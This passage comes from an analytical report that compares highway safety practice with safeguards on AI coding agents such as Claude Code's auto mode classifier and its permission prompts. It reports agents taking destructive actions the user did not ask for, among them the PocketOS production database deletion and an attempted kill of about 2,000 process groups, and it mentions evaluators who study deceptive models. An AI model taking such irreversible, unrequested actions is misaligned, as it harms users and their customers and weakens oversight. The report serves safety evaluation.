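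*Counting the Bandages* (2026) proposes a similar calculation for tools that save time but let more errors through. It divides the minutes saved per task by the extra defects per task to get a "break-even defect cost". Suppose an assistant saves 12 minutes on each report but leaves two more undetected errors in every 100 reports. The break-even is 12 ÷ 0.02, or 600 minutes, so the assistant is worth using only if an error takes less than ten hours to fix on average. Health economists use the same kind of ratio to decide whether a treatment is worth its price. The calculation suits AI products because a developer can publish the break-even figure without knowing how long errors take to fix, and each customer can compare it with their own repair times.

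### Data the sum still needs

The least certain number in the agent example is the 100 destructive commands per million. If the rate were only one per million, the break-even loss for the classifier compared with no safeguard would rise from $90 to about $9,000. Road engineers have traffic counts and at least a rough encroachment rate. An AI company needs a similar measure of how often its product gets into a situation where someone could be hurt or lose something.

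OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent is a figure of this kind. It shows how many people are at risk, but not how many come to harm or whether the chatbot's answer makes a difference. The 9 percent failure rate from OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests does not provide that information either.

Anthropic has published figures on the harm that agents do in ordinary use. It had a model grade the harm, from 0 to 10, in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Serious harm (a score of 7 or more) that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

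We cannot use these percentages directly in the calculation because they are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. Suppose the system flags 1 percent of manual sessions but 3 percent of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 0.063 percent of all manual sessions and 0.072 percent of auto mode sessions, which reverses the ranking. Users also choose their mode, and may choose differently for risky work. The severity scale doesn't assign monetary values to harms either, so we cannot use it to tell how many deleted tables are as bad as one leak.

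Collections of AI incidents lack a denominator for calculating how often harm occurs. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gathered 478 cases of harm from incident databases and earlier research, excluding deliberate misuse, then merged similar cases, even from different organisations, which left 261. Merging makes sense for studying why systems fail, but it removes the repetition that would show which failures are common.

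News reports are also a poor basis for rates. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that sorts news stories into actual incidents, potential hazards and other information. The OECD's *Anthropic Introduces Claude Code 'Auto Mode' with Safety Guardrails* (2026) classes the launch of auto mode as other information because the articles reported no harm. The monitor can pick up a deleted company database that makes the news, but not the thousands of deletions that users may have undone within a minute. Counting only the disasters would make agents look more dangerous than they are, as police reports do with concrete barriers.

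Some of the losses a safeguard prevents would fall on people outside the company that pays for it. RSAP counts crash costs to society, whoever bears them. A software firm deciding what to build may count only its own refunds, lawsuits and lost customers. Suppose a delay on deletions costs a host $500 for each loss it prevents, and the average loss costs customers $10,000 but the host only $200. Society gains from the delay, but the host is $300 worse off for each loss prevented. When PocketOS lost its database, the car rental firms that spent Saturday without their bookings were not even Railway's customers. Liability law can make a company count more of these costs, but only if the people who bear them can sue and win.

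Sophisticated users may learn to get around a control while ordinary users are still blocked by mistake. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) raises this problem in scientific publishing, where journals try to detect improper use of AI. An average cost per false block would hide the difference between the two groups.

Two recent papers offer parts of a fuller method, though both deal with deliberate misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a developer could estimate yearly deaths or financial damage without an AI assistant, with an unprotected one and with a protected one. This resembles the crash-cost half of RSAP, since it measures what the safeguard prevents. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) also counts the benefits a safeguard blocks, in a model of AI systems that anyone can download and modify. In that model, safeguards that skilled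 users can remove are still worthwhile if the casual misuse they deter, plus any irreversible harm they avoid, outweighs the delay to defensive work and the other benefits lost. A safeguard could pass or fail this test, so a developer would have to measure each of these effects.

### Vision Zero and the price of a life

Vision Zero, a policy Sweden adopted in 1997, rejects some of these trade-offs on principle. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, describes the policy's ethical rule as refusing to trade life and health for mobility or other benefits of road transport. Designers may accept collisions and minor injuries, but not deaths or serious injuries.

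A hypothetical AI example shows why someone might want such a rule. Suppose removing a safeguard would save ten seconds a week for each of 800 million users. That is about 2.2 million hours a week, worth $44 million at $20 an hour. If a statistical life is valued at $14.2 million, the change would pass a simple cost-benefit test even if it killed three people a week. But the value of a statistical life is estimated from the small risks people accept in return for something they want themselves. It doesn't obviously justify saving a little time for millions of users while harming a few vulnerable ones.

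A guardrail warrant involves a different trade-off, between lives and public money that could protect people elsewhere. If $1 million would prevent one death on a back road or three at a busy junction, an agency that refuses to compare them may choose the back road and save two fewer people. An agency that aims for zero deaths still faces this choice. The European Transport Safety Council argued in 1997 for numerical targets and step-by-step progress because zero would not come overnight, and an agency working in steps has to decide which roads to treat first.

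Vision Zero changes what happens to a site that fails its warrant. Under a cost-benefit rule, an agency can leave the trees beside a quiet road and do nothing more. Vision Zero keeps the agency responsible for the danger, so if a guardrail costs too much, it has to look for another remedy, such as a lower speed limit.

An AI company could combine the two approaches by using costs and benefits to rank safeguards against lost files and wasted hours, but refusing to accept more deaths for the sake of convenience. That rule would settle the ten-second example, but not whether a chatbot should answer medical questions, because refusing them might prevent some deaths from bad advice and cause others by withholding good advice. The company would still have to estimate how many deaths refusing would prevent and how many it would cause.

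### Harms too rare to average

Averages work poorly for disasters that have rarely or never happened. Until the 1980s, engineers designed American bridge railings to hold a fixed load and did not have to crash-test them. Ross traces the change to accidents in which vehicles broke through the railings and killed several people at once. Two of these happened in May 1976, when a school bus crashed in Martinez, California, and a truck carrying ammonia crashed in Houston. Researchers then developed railings to hold heavy vehicles, along with warrants for where to use them. But when Ross wrote in the 1990s, agencies still had not widely installed the strongest railings.

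The formula can handle a rare disaster in principle, by multiplying its small probability by its huge cost, but nobody may know the probability. If a million agent sessions pass without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a million, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For a catastrophe costing $1 billion, the expected loss could then be anything from almost nothing to $3,000 a session. A company could justify nearly any safeguard, or none, by choosing a figure within that range.

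Software failures can also happen together. A faulty update to an agent could delete files for thousands of customers at once, whereas a weak guardrail endangers only the people who crash into it. A company that loses everything in one such incident cannot make up for it with years of small savings.

For harms like these, limiting the largest possible loss is more dependable than estimating the average loss. Anthropic says auto mode stopped several actions on the company's own systems, including one that would have killed processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running programs. Deletions queued after it would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of specialised chips. A cap on how many programs an agent can stop at once would limit that damage, even if no one knew how often agents attempt such actions.

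Human review is also much cheaper when it covers only the most dangerous commands. In the invented example, having people check all one million commands in addition to the classifier cost $83,000. If only 1,000 of those commands could affect live systems, checking just those would cost about $83.

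## How safeguards perform once in use

Analysts weighing a safeguard's costs and benefits usually assume it will work as well in use as in tests. But testers install guardrails correctly and in good soil, while on real roads crews make installation mistakes and earlier crashes leave damage. The tests also leave out sliding and spinning vehicles, which account for about half of run-off-road crashes, according to an AASHTO estimate that Chitturi and colleagues cite. Ross considered in-service evaluation, which measures how hardware performs under these conditions, "the weak link" in judging safety features.

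### The missing curve

The breakaway cable terminal became the most widely used guardrail end in the United States, and its use grew fastest in the 1970s and 1980s. Ross judged that it generally worked well if crews installed it properly, with a curve in the rail (the flare) and the tip set back from the line of the rail (the offset). Crews often left out both, and terminals installed without the flare injured people badly. When a car hits the end of the rail, a curved rail bends more easily than a straight one, which is very stiff.

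A crash test of a correctly installed terminal could not reveal this problem. Ross also pointed out that experienced contractors may install a device while a highway agency's own staff repair it, perhaps without the same training. He found that these problems tend to grow as designs become more complex, so he recommended simple designs with standard parts.

Baxter (2005), in *In-Service Performance Evaluation and Continuous Monitoring of Roadside Safety Features*, recalls that in the late 1980s FHWA accepted crash-tested devices as experimental, then upgraded them to operational once enough crash data showed that they worked. But several states were reluctant to install anything labelled experimental, and many thought the evaluations were slow and expensive. FHWA dropped the two-stage procedure, and most states stopped doing formal evaluations. By November 2005, Baxter thought that monitoring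 of roadside features was "minimal at best". In September 2005, FHWA had approved a guardrail end without knowing that its manufacturer had changed the design.

### The ET-Plus dispute

The ET-Plus is an energy-absorbing guardrail end. Engineers at the Texas A&M Transportation Institute (TTI) designed it, and Trinity Highway Products makes it under licence. Guide channels feed the rail into a steel head that flattens it. In 2005 Trinity narrowed the channels from five inches to four and altered other parts of the head to fit. Judge Patrick Higginbotham described what happened next in a 2017 appeal ruling, reprinted in an *Appendix* (2018) filed with the Supreme Court.

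A Trinity vice president estimated in a 2004 email that narrower channels would save $2 a unit, or $50,000 a year. "I'm feeling that we could make this change with no announcement", he wrote. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *ET Plus® Development History* (2014) gives an engineering reason, which could also be true: the five-inch channels had more room than necessary.

In May 2005 TTI crash-tested the ET-Plus on a taller guardrail. TTI's report, which Trinity sent to FHWA, covered the new height but not the narrower channels. Trinity and TTI say that Trinity supplied a drawing of the new head and that TTI left it out of the report by mistake. FHWA approved the taller system that September.

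Joshua Harman, a guardrail installer who had once made a competing product, collected several ET-Plus heads and concluded that the changes were making them jam. He took his findings to FHWA in January 2012 and sued Trinity that March under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any award. He argued that Trinity had falsely certified that the altered product met federal requirements, so the government had paid for units it had never properly accepted.

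FHWA did not support Harman. In June 2014 it stated that the 2005 tests had included the narrower channels and that the product had been eligible for federal money ever since. The first trial ended in a mistrial, but in October 2014 a second jury found for Harman and put the government's loss at $175 million. Tripled damages and penalties brought the judgment to about $663 million.

After the verdict, FHWA had Trinity arrange eight new crash tests at an independent laboratory, four at each of two rail heights. FHWA (2015) concluded that the ET-Plus met the criteria in all eight. One test dented the car's door, so the agency checked how badly people had been hurt in hundreds of real crashes with similar damage. A task force also reviewed measurements of more than 1,000 installed units and found that the tested units were representative.

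The appeals court reversed the judgment on 29 September 2017. According to Justia's summary, *Harman v. Trinity Industries, Inc* (2017), the court found that FHWA had consistently treated the ET-Plus as eligible, so any misstatements were not material to its decision to pay. The court did not decide whether Trinity's statements were false or whether the terminal was safe.

Harman's strongest point was that FHWA approved the 2005 system without knowing about the change. Trinity's strongest point was that an FHWA official later watched the 2005 test footage and concluded that the head had the narrower channels. Higginbotham found no evidence to the contrary and thought the retests rebutted much of Harman's case. Both sides had a stake in the outcome. A prospectus for Harman's company described a recall as a billion-dollar opportunity, and TTI had both designed and tested the product. But even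 an innocent omission would have left state engineers with no reason to compare crashes before and after the change.

### What the field studies found

The retests used standard conditions, so they could not show how the ET-Plus performed in the full range of real crashes. A University of Alabama at Birmingham study examined crashes in Missouri and Ohio and found the ET-Plus 2.86 times as likely to produce a death as its predecessor, the ET-2000, and 1.36 times as likely to produce a severe injury, according to WMAR's *Popular guardrail lining roadways more dangerous than earlier model, study says*. All four of FHWA's peer reviewers considered the findings questionable or invalid. One objection was that the study included only fatal and severe crashes. A terminal that turned many severe injuries into minor ones but prevented no deaths could look deadlier in such data, because deaths would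 make up a larger share of the remaining cases.

Chitturi and colleagues included crashes of every severity when they compared the ET-Plus with the SKT, a rival design, in Wisconsin:

| | ET-Plus | SKT |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 44 | 407 |
| Fatal crashes | 4 (9%) | 3 (0.7%) |
| Fatal crashes and those with definite injuries | 12 (27%) | 91 (22%) |
| Property damage only | 28 (64%) | 276 (68%) |

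The two designs differed significantly across the full range of severities, mainly because of the deaths. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers grouped deaths with definite injuries, which they did partly because police often misjudge how serious an injury is. But police seldom misjudge a death, so the grouping also hides the most reliable difference in the data. Still, with only 44 ET-Plus crashes, the true share that are fatal could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 22 percent. Chitturi and colleagues call the result "suggestive only".

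The Joint AASHTO-FHWA Task Force's *Safety Analysis of Extruding W-Beam Guardrail Terminal Crashes* started with 1,231 cases from across the country and examined 161 in detail. It found that these terminals could perform poorly when a car hit them with its side or front corner, when the impact energy was very high, or when crews had installed them badly. The evidence did not suggest that these problems were limited to the ET-Plus, one model of these terminals. But most of the cases were severe crashes involving the ET-Plus, so the task force could not compare designs or estimate how often they failed.

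These studies do not settle whether the narrower channels made the ET-Plus more dangerous on the road. The retests are good evidence that it met the standard, but the Wisconsin deaths are a reason to keep investigating. Better records would have helped, since Chitturi's team could not identify the type of guardrail end in more than half of the crashes it found.

### How agencies evaluate hardware now

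An in-service evaluation covers much the same questions as a crash test, but for real crashes. The National Academies' *Data Collection Practices for Use with In-Service Performance Evaluations* (2024) describes the two stages set out in guidelines published in 2022. An agency first combines records it already has, such as police reports and repair bills. It can stop there if these show acceptable performance, but if questions remain, it sends people to crash sites to photograph and measure the damage.

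Transportation agencies can evaluate roadside hardware in service. In a pilot from 2015 to 2019, four state transportation departments and the Pennsylvania Turnpike Commission collected data on guardrail ends as part of their normal response to crashes. The pilot tested the method and did not compare products (FHWA, 2021). For *Multi-State In-Service Performance Evaluations of Roadside Safety Hardware* (2022), Carrigan, Ray and colleagues trained ten agencies to use the new evaluation guidelines, and their pilot produced nine evaluations.

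Few agencies routinely evaluate how roadside safety features perform in service. Carrigan and colleagues report that some lack the money or staff, and that others are unsure what to do with the results. According to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *In-Service Performance Evaluation (ISPE) of Roadway Safety Features*, only eight states are partners in a joint evaluation programme, and their commitments total $780,000. Other states may run their own evaluations. Agencies across the country have been raising their standard guardrail from 27¾ to 31 inches, largely because of crash tests, without knowing how many deaths or serious injuries the change will prevent.

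### Anthropic's flagged sessions

AI companies have an advantage over highway agencies because their products can record what happens in use. Anthropic's comparison of Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 is early field evidence for a safeguard. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged manual sessions and 2.4 percent of flagged auto mode sessions, and Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

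Like the Alabama study, the comparison leaves out most of the uneventful cases, so a higher flagging rate in auto mode could hide an equal or higher rate of harm. This could happen if the safety system flags attempts that the classifier has blocked, because those harmless sessions would lower the auto mode percentage. Anthropic does not explain what triggers a flag, so this is only a possibility.

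The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Auto mode was still optional, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The result agrees with the planted-command experiment, which makes a real benefit more likely, but it does not show how large that benefit is.

Anthropic's rollout of auto mode allows a better comparison. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several individual and team plans, while Enterprise customers still had to turn it on. Anthropic could measure harm across all sessions in both groups before and after that date. Researchers measured the effect of rumble strips by similarly comparing treated and untreated roads.

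### Safeguards missing from the developer interface

An AI safeguard can also be missing where people use the product, just as the flare can be missing from an installed breakaway cable terminal. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14 percent of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

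Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which other companies use to build their own products. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface. If so, inactive safeguards explain little of Claude's error rate.

Even if Anthropic's explanation were correct, it would still matter to voters, because someone using another company's app cannot easily tell which of Claude's safeguards the app includes. Railway had a similar gap before the PocketOS deletion, when its 48-hour delay covered the dashboard but not the API. Developers should therefore test a safeguard through every route into the product and leave it on by default where possible.

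### Counting AI incidents

American road data come from a system that does not depend on manufacturers or journalists. State laws require drivers or police to report many crashes, and states send details of every fatal crash on a public road to a federal census, the Fatality Analysis Reporting System. AI incident collections work differently:

| Record | What it counts | Who must report | Denominator |
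|---|---|---|---|
| Federal fatality census | Crashes on public roads that kill someone within 30 days | States, using police and other official records | Miles driven, vehicles or population |
| Police crash reports | Crashes above a state's reporting threshold that police learn about | Drivers or police, under state law | Miles driven or local traffic counts |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents described in published reports, which anyone can submit | Nobody | None |
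| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards in news stories | Nobody | None |

Both AI collections include the PocketOS deletion, and both show the risk of relying on early news. The AI Incident Database holds a copy of Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), which calls the loss irretrievable, although Railway later restored the data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* has an AI-generated summary that reports significant data loss. The entry also lists real estate among the industries involved, although PocketOS makes software for car rental firms.

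Police reports have errors too. Chitturi's team had to read 28,831 of them by hand because officers sometimes entered the wrong code for what a car had hit. The reports also did not reliably identify the guardrail product, so the team had to work it out from photographs. The PocketOS entries are more useful here because they name both the tool and the model.

But neither AI collection can show whether agents are becoming safer. If the number of reported deletions doubled in a year, agents might have become more careless, more people might have used them, or journalists might have become more interested. Deletions can also go unreported because the user and the software company may be the only ones who know about them, whereas a road death is hard to hide. A better system would require companies to report defined types of serious harm, along with the number of sessions in which each could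 have occurred.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could check such figures if they had access to company records. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

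OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

This kind of access could help with the problems that made the ET-Plus dispute hard to settle. FHWA relied on a test report that omitted a design change, while an evaluator inside a company might see such a change directly. An evaluator could also ask Anthropic how many sessions took place in each mode and how many its safety system flagged.

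It is less certain that the evaluators will look at ordinary user error. METR and Apollo are best known for studying dangerous capabilities and models that deceive people or resist control, not everyday problems such as missed deadlines or deleted invoices. They also lack the legal powers of bank examiners and depend on agreements with the companies they assess. Their reports will be more convincing if they include findings that a company would rather not have published.

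### Field evidence expires

Trinity changed a few dimensions of the ET-Plus in 2005, and people were still arguing about the effects ten years later. An AI developer can change a model or a safeguard every week. Anthropic's 7 August post includes an outside test of how well coding agents resist attacks, using the versions available on 17 July. Before the post came out, OpenAI released a new version of the safeguard tested in its product, which Anthropic warned could change the results.

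Users also change their behaviour. In June, the share of Claude Code's command-line users with rules that let some commands run without approval was rising by about one percentage point a week. A measurement of manual approval made in spring could so be out of date by autumn, even if the software had not changed.

Under the crash-test rules that applied to the ET-Plus, engineers were supposed to repeat a test if they were reasonably uncertain how a design change would affect the result. Engineers can often predict the effect of adding or removing an inch of steel, but AI developers are much less able to predict how retraining a model will affect its behaviour. Developers should therefore repeat their main safety tests after every model change and record which version was involved in each incident.

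The developer of a popular product can collect new evidence quickly. If serious harm occurs in one session in 1,000 and an update halves that rate, the developer would need about 47,000 sessions with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. That would take just over an hour per version at a million sessions a day, but about three months per version at 500 a day.

Some harms take longer to appear, no matter how many people use the product. The bookkeeper may not notice her missing invoices until the end of the month, and by then the developer may have replaced the version that deleted them.

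## Speed, risk compensation and people outside the vehicle

Clear zones and guardrails protect people in a car that has left the road. They do much less for pedestrians beside the road, and critics argue that they can put pedestrians in more danger, because drivers go faster on a road that looks wide and clear.

The 1940 edition of American engineers' main design policy warned that "wider lanes and shoulders may invite higher speeds", according to *Safe Streets, Livable Streets*, a doctoral dissertation by Dumbaugh (2005). By 2001 the policy called for "as high a design speed as practical" for safety. Dumbaugh traces the change to the 1960s, when engineers began designing for drivers' most extreme mistakes. Designing for extremes works for bridges, since a bridge that can hold 60 tons can also hold 30. But a street built for 60 mph may not be safe as a 30 mph street, because drivers may go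 faster than 30.

### Two miles of Florida main street

Dumbaugh tested the idea on "livable" streets, where trees, lamp posts or parked cars stand between the traffic and the sidewalk. He first compared two 0.9-mile sections of Colonial Drive in Orlando that differed mainly in lane width and the distance to fixed objects. The livable section had fewer crashes into objects and fewer injuries from 1999 to 2003, according to Roads & Bridges' *APA finds pedestrian-friendly streets are safer than conventionally-designed urban roads*. Nobody died and no pedestrian was hurt between intersections on that section.

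Two short sections of one road can differ for many reasons, so Dumbaugh then studied three more roads in the Florida towns of DeLand and Ocala. Each runs from a historic downtown to the suburbs. He measured the roadsides himself, divided the roads into 109 quarter-mile segments and matched them with five years of crash records. The livable sections totaled two miles and had trees and posts only 2 to 4 feet from traffic.

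| Crashes per mile over five years | All urban sections | Livable sections |
|---|---|---|
| Into roadside objects | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Into roadside objects, with injuries | 2.3 | 0 |
| Midblock (away from intersections and driveways) | 15.2 | 7.0 |
| Midblock, with injuries | 10.0 | 5.5 |

The livable sections also carried less traffic. *Research*, an article from the Congress for the New Urbanism, reports that Dumbaugh's 2006 paper on the same roads found 40 percent fewer midblock crashes on the livable sections after adjusting for traffic. Dumbaugh reports a 67 percent reduction per vehicle mile in crashes into roadside objects, but the reduction calculated from his rates for the individual roads is only about 35 percent. The difference arises because his average seems to include only two of the four crashes on the livable sections.

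The livable sections had no roadside crashes with injuries. At the average rate for their traffic, they would have had three or four, and the chance of having none by luck is about 3 percent. That is decent evidence, but it comes from only two miles of road.

Dumbaugh also fitted a statistical model that adjusted for traffic, speed limits, lanes and medians. Livable segments had about 78 percent fewer roadside crashes than the model would otherwise predict, with a plausible range from 21 to 94 percent. Each extra foot of clear ground was associated with about 4 percent fewer roadside crashes, though that could be chance. So the livable streets did better despite having less clear ground, but the model provides no evidence that clear ground is itself harmful.

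Dumbaugh thinks the difference is speed. One of the livable sections passes through a university campus, with 12-foot lanes and mature trees close to the road. He followed five cars along it late one morning and watched his speedometer. All five went between 25 and 30 mph, within the 30 mph limit, and the section had no roadside crashes in five years. Five cars in an hour is a small sample, but their speeds on such wide lanes suggest that narrowing lanes is not the only way to slow drivers down. In his model, wider lanes were associated with fewer midblock crashes, which is evidence against the view that every wide feature makes a street more dangerous.

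He also visited the sites of 51 crashes into trees and poles. At least 33 were at an intersection or driveway, and the object often stood just behind the side street, where a car that took the turn too fast would hit it. He nearly had such a crash himself when he turned off a road with a 55 mph limit and found his car heading for a ditch. Two people had been injured there in the five years he studied. The ditch was 36 feet from the main road, outside a 30-foot clear zone, so an inspector checking the clear zone would have left it in place while removing a mailbox and a signpost that nobody had hit.

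The low crash counts have other possible explanations. Downtown streets have frequent traffic lights, which slow cars whether or not there are trees. Short blocks also leave less road that counts as midblock, so some crashes may have been counted as intersection crashes instead. J. L. Gattis, an engineer who replied to the Colonial Drive article, argued that the studies were not conclusive, which seems right on this evidence. But the studies do make it hard to defend the assumption that moving trees back must make a city street safer.

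### Where the evidence for clear zones comes from

The best defence of clear zones is that engineers developed them for fast rural roads. Ewing and Dumbaugh (2009), in *What the Traffic Safety Literature Tells Us*, accept that wide shoulders and gentle curves improve safety on these roads, particularly those with two lanes. Drivers there are already going fast enough that hitting a tree can kill them, and there are fewer pedestrians to endanger and fewer side streets to turn into.

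AASHTO's guidance recommended at least 18 inches between the road and fixed objects on streets with kerbs, according to *The Safety Benefits Added By Lateral Roadside Clearance To Urban Streets*, so it did not demand a 30-foot clear zone on every city street. But designers often went further. SSTI's *Why “forgiving roadways” are not the solution in urban areas* criticises an AASHTO document on older drivers for recommending wider lanes and shoulders on all kinds of road. A commentary on Dumbaugh's 2005 article suggests that city designers borrowed from the best evidence they had, because most research money had gone to rural and high-speed roads.

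Some of the evidence they borrowed was also weaker than it looked. In Dumbaugh's data, 80 percent of crashes into roadside trees happened within 20 feet of traffic. Earlier researchers had used similar figures to argue that a 20-foot clear zone would prevent most of these crashes, but most of the road had something to hit within 20 feet. When Dumbaugh compared the crashes with the distances to roadside objects along the whole road, the chance of a crash barely changed up to 15 feet and fell only slightly beyond that.

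### Peltzman's claim about safer cars

Speeding up because a road looks forgiving is an example of risk compensation, the tendency to behave less carefully when protection makes an activity feel safer. The best-known argument about it concerns cars. In the 1960s the federal government began to require seat belts, padded instrument panels, better brakes, tougher windscreens and energy-absorbing steering columns. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) asked whether drivers had responded by taking more risks.

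The economist Sam Peltzman concluded that the car safety rules had not reduced deaths at all, because fewer deaths inside cars were offset by more deaths outside them, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. The summary of his 1975 study is milder, describing the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

Peltzman's claim of full cancellation has not held up well. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that several other researchers had found large reductions in occupant deaths, and that Peltzman had relied on national trends. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, reran Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no sign that drivers had offset the benefit. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety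 regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it.

Peltzman later called his study "a primitive piece of work" in a Chicago Booth Review interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. He says his critics accept that people respond to protection and disagree only about how much. He also objects to being seen as an opponent of seat belts.

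The effect of safety equipment depends heavily on how much drivers change their behavior in response. Suppose 100 people in cars and 20 pedestrians die each year, and new equipment cuts an occupant's chance of dying in a crash by 20 percent. Drivers may then become less careful, which would raise the number of crashes of every kind.

| | Occupant deaths | Pedestrian deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
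| Before | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Safer cars, same driving | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safer cars, 5% more crashes | 84 | 21 | 105 |
| Safer cars, 20% more crashes | 96 | 24 | 120 |

If crashes rise by 5 percent, a quarter of the benefit is lost, but the equipment still saves 15 lives. Total deaths return to their original level only if crashes rise by 20 percent. Pedestrians are at greater risk in both cases, because they are exposed to the extra crashes and the equipment doesn't protect them. A safety measure can therefore be well worth having overall and still leave people outside the car worse off.

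People probably compensate more for protection they can see or feel. A driver notices a broad, empty shoulder, but a breakaway signpost looks much like a rigid one, and few people know what kind of steering column they have. This would explain how drivers could speed up on wide roads without cancelling the benefit of better hardware. None of these studies tests that explanation directly.

### Do AI users compensate?

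Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users have either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that an agent uses to operate a computer. These users did the equivalent of taking off a seat belt, whereas the theory of risk compensation predicts that drivers will keep the seat belt on and drive faster because of it.

Annoyance is the more likely reason, as it was for Gusto's engineers. The 62 percent figure also combines very different choices. Someone who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command counts the same as someone who turned off every check on a computer full of customer records.

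Auto mode is a better place to look for risk compensation, because its users keep the protection and may take more risks because of it. Anthropic promotes it as a way to leave agents working for longer, and says that auto mode users at its business customers submit about 25 percent more pull requests, or proposed code changes. People who chose auto mode may have been more productive already, so the feature may not have caused the whole increase. But a user who hands over more work because an automated check is in place is compensating in the way Peltzman described.

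Judging by the earlier cost-benefit example, running more commands would probably not by itself cancel the benefit. Out of a million commands, about 86 destructive ones would run with approval prompts and 11 with the classifier. If auto mode users ran 25 percent more commands, the number of destructive ones would rise from 11 to 14. They would have to run nearly eight times as many commands to reach 86.

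Giving agents wider access could cancel the classifier's safety benefit more easily than having them run more commands. A programmer who trusts the classifier might let an agent work on a live database instead of a copy, and one mistake there could do far more damage than eight on the copy. A company that wants to measure risk compensation should therefore record what its users let their agents access as well as how many commands the agents run.

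A direct test of risk compensation would give two groups of programmers the same agent and the same classifier, but tell only one group about the classifier. If that group granted more access or checked less of the work, the difference would be compensation. Anthropic's planted-command experiment did not test this, because it varied the commands people saw and not how protected they felt.

### Lost attention and lost skill

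The testers' falling catch rate in that experiment looks like fatigue, which a break might cure. Lost skill is harder to get back, and people can lose it even when a tool works well, because they practice less.

There is some evidence of this in medicine. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that doctors did without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards.

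The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use the tool, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. It also does not show whether patients were worse off overall, since the tool may have found growths that doctors would have missed. The result matters most when the tool is unavailable.

Claude Code creates a similar situation by design when it returns to manual approval after repeated blocks. By then the agent is probably doing something unusual, and the user may not have read a command closely for weeks. Airlines have pilots practise in simulators for this kind of problem. A company could similarly show users a harmless planted command from time to time and tell them afterwards whether they caught it, although people who already find prompts tiresome might be annoyed.

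### Roads that show drivers how fast to go

Streets can also be built to discourage speed. Engineers call a road self-explaining when its appearance leads drivers to choose a suitable speed without relying on signs. *Zero Road Deaths and Serious Injuries* (2016), a report by the intergovernmental International Transport Forum, lists long straights, wide lanes, smooth surfaces and open surroundings among the features that make people drive faster. Short straights, narrow lanes, rough surfaces and enclosed surroundings slow them down.

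The Dutch sort their roads into three categories. Through roads carry traffic over long distances, access roads lead to people's homes, and distributor roads connect the two. Roads in each category should share a distinctive look, so that a driver turning into a residential street can tell he has left the main road. When an urban district in New Zealand tried this approach, crashes fell by 43 percent and their cost by half over five years. The International Transport Forum gives no comparison with similar districts, so some of that improvement might have happened anyway.

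The same report describes a speed limit as "credible" when it fits what drivers expect from the look of the road. Drivers tend to ignore a 50 km/h sign on a road that looks built for 80. Permission prompts lose credibility in much the same way because most appear before plainly safe commands, though this comparison is an inference.

PocketOS shows the opposite failure, in which nothing about a powerful token or a live volume suggested caution. Railway could have made both easier to recognise by naming tokens after the most dangerous thing they allow and requiring a different credential for live data. A programming tool could also turn the whole screen red when an agent enters a live system. It is unclear whether this would slow a programmer down as trees slow a driver, and he might get used to it within a week.

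### What a body can bear

Self-explaining streets are one part of the Safe System approach, which designs roads, vehicles and speeds together so that human error does not kill. Vision Zero supplies its ethical aim, and physics supplies many of its limits. A moving car's energy is:

kinetic energy = ½ m v²

Here m is the car's mass and v its speed. A 1,500 kg car has about 60 kilojoules of kinetic energy at 20 mph, 135 at 30 mph and 240 at 40 mph, so doubling the speed quadruples the energy.

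Higher speed also leaves less time to prevent an impact. Suppose a child steps into the road 48 feet ahead of a car. The driver takes one second to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. At 20 mph, the car stops just as it reaches the child. At 30 mph, it hits the child at more than 28 mph. At 40 mph, it reaches the child before the driver has touched the brake.

Estimates of how many pedestrians survive vary considerably. The older estimates below come from Ewing and Dumbaugh, and the newer ones come from the National Academies' *Safe System Design* (2025).

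| Impact speed | Pedestrians who survive | Source |
|---|---|---|
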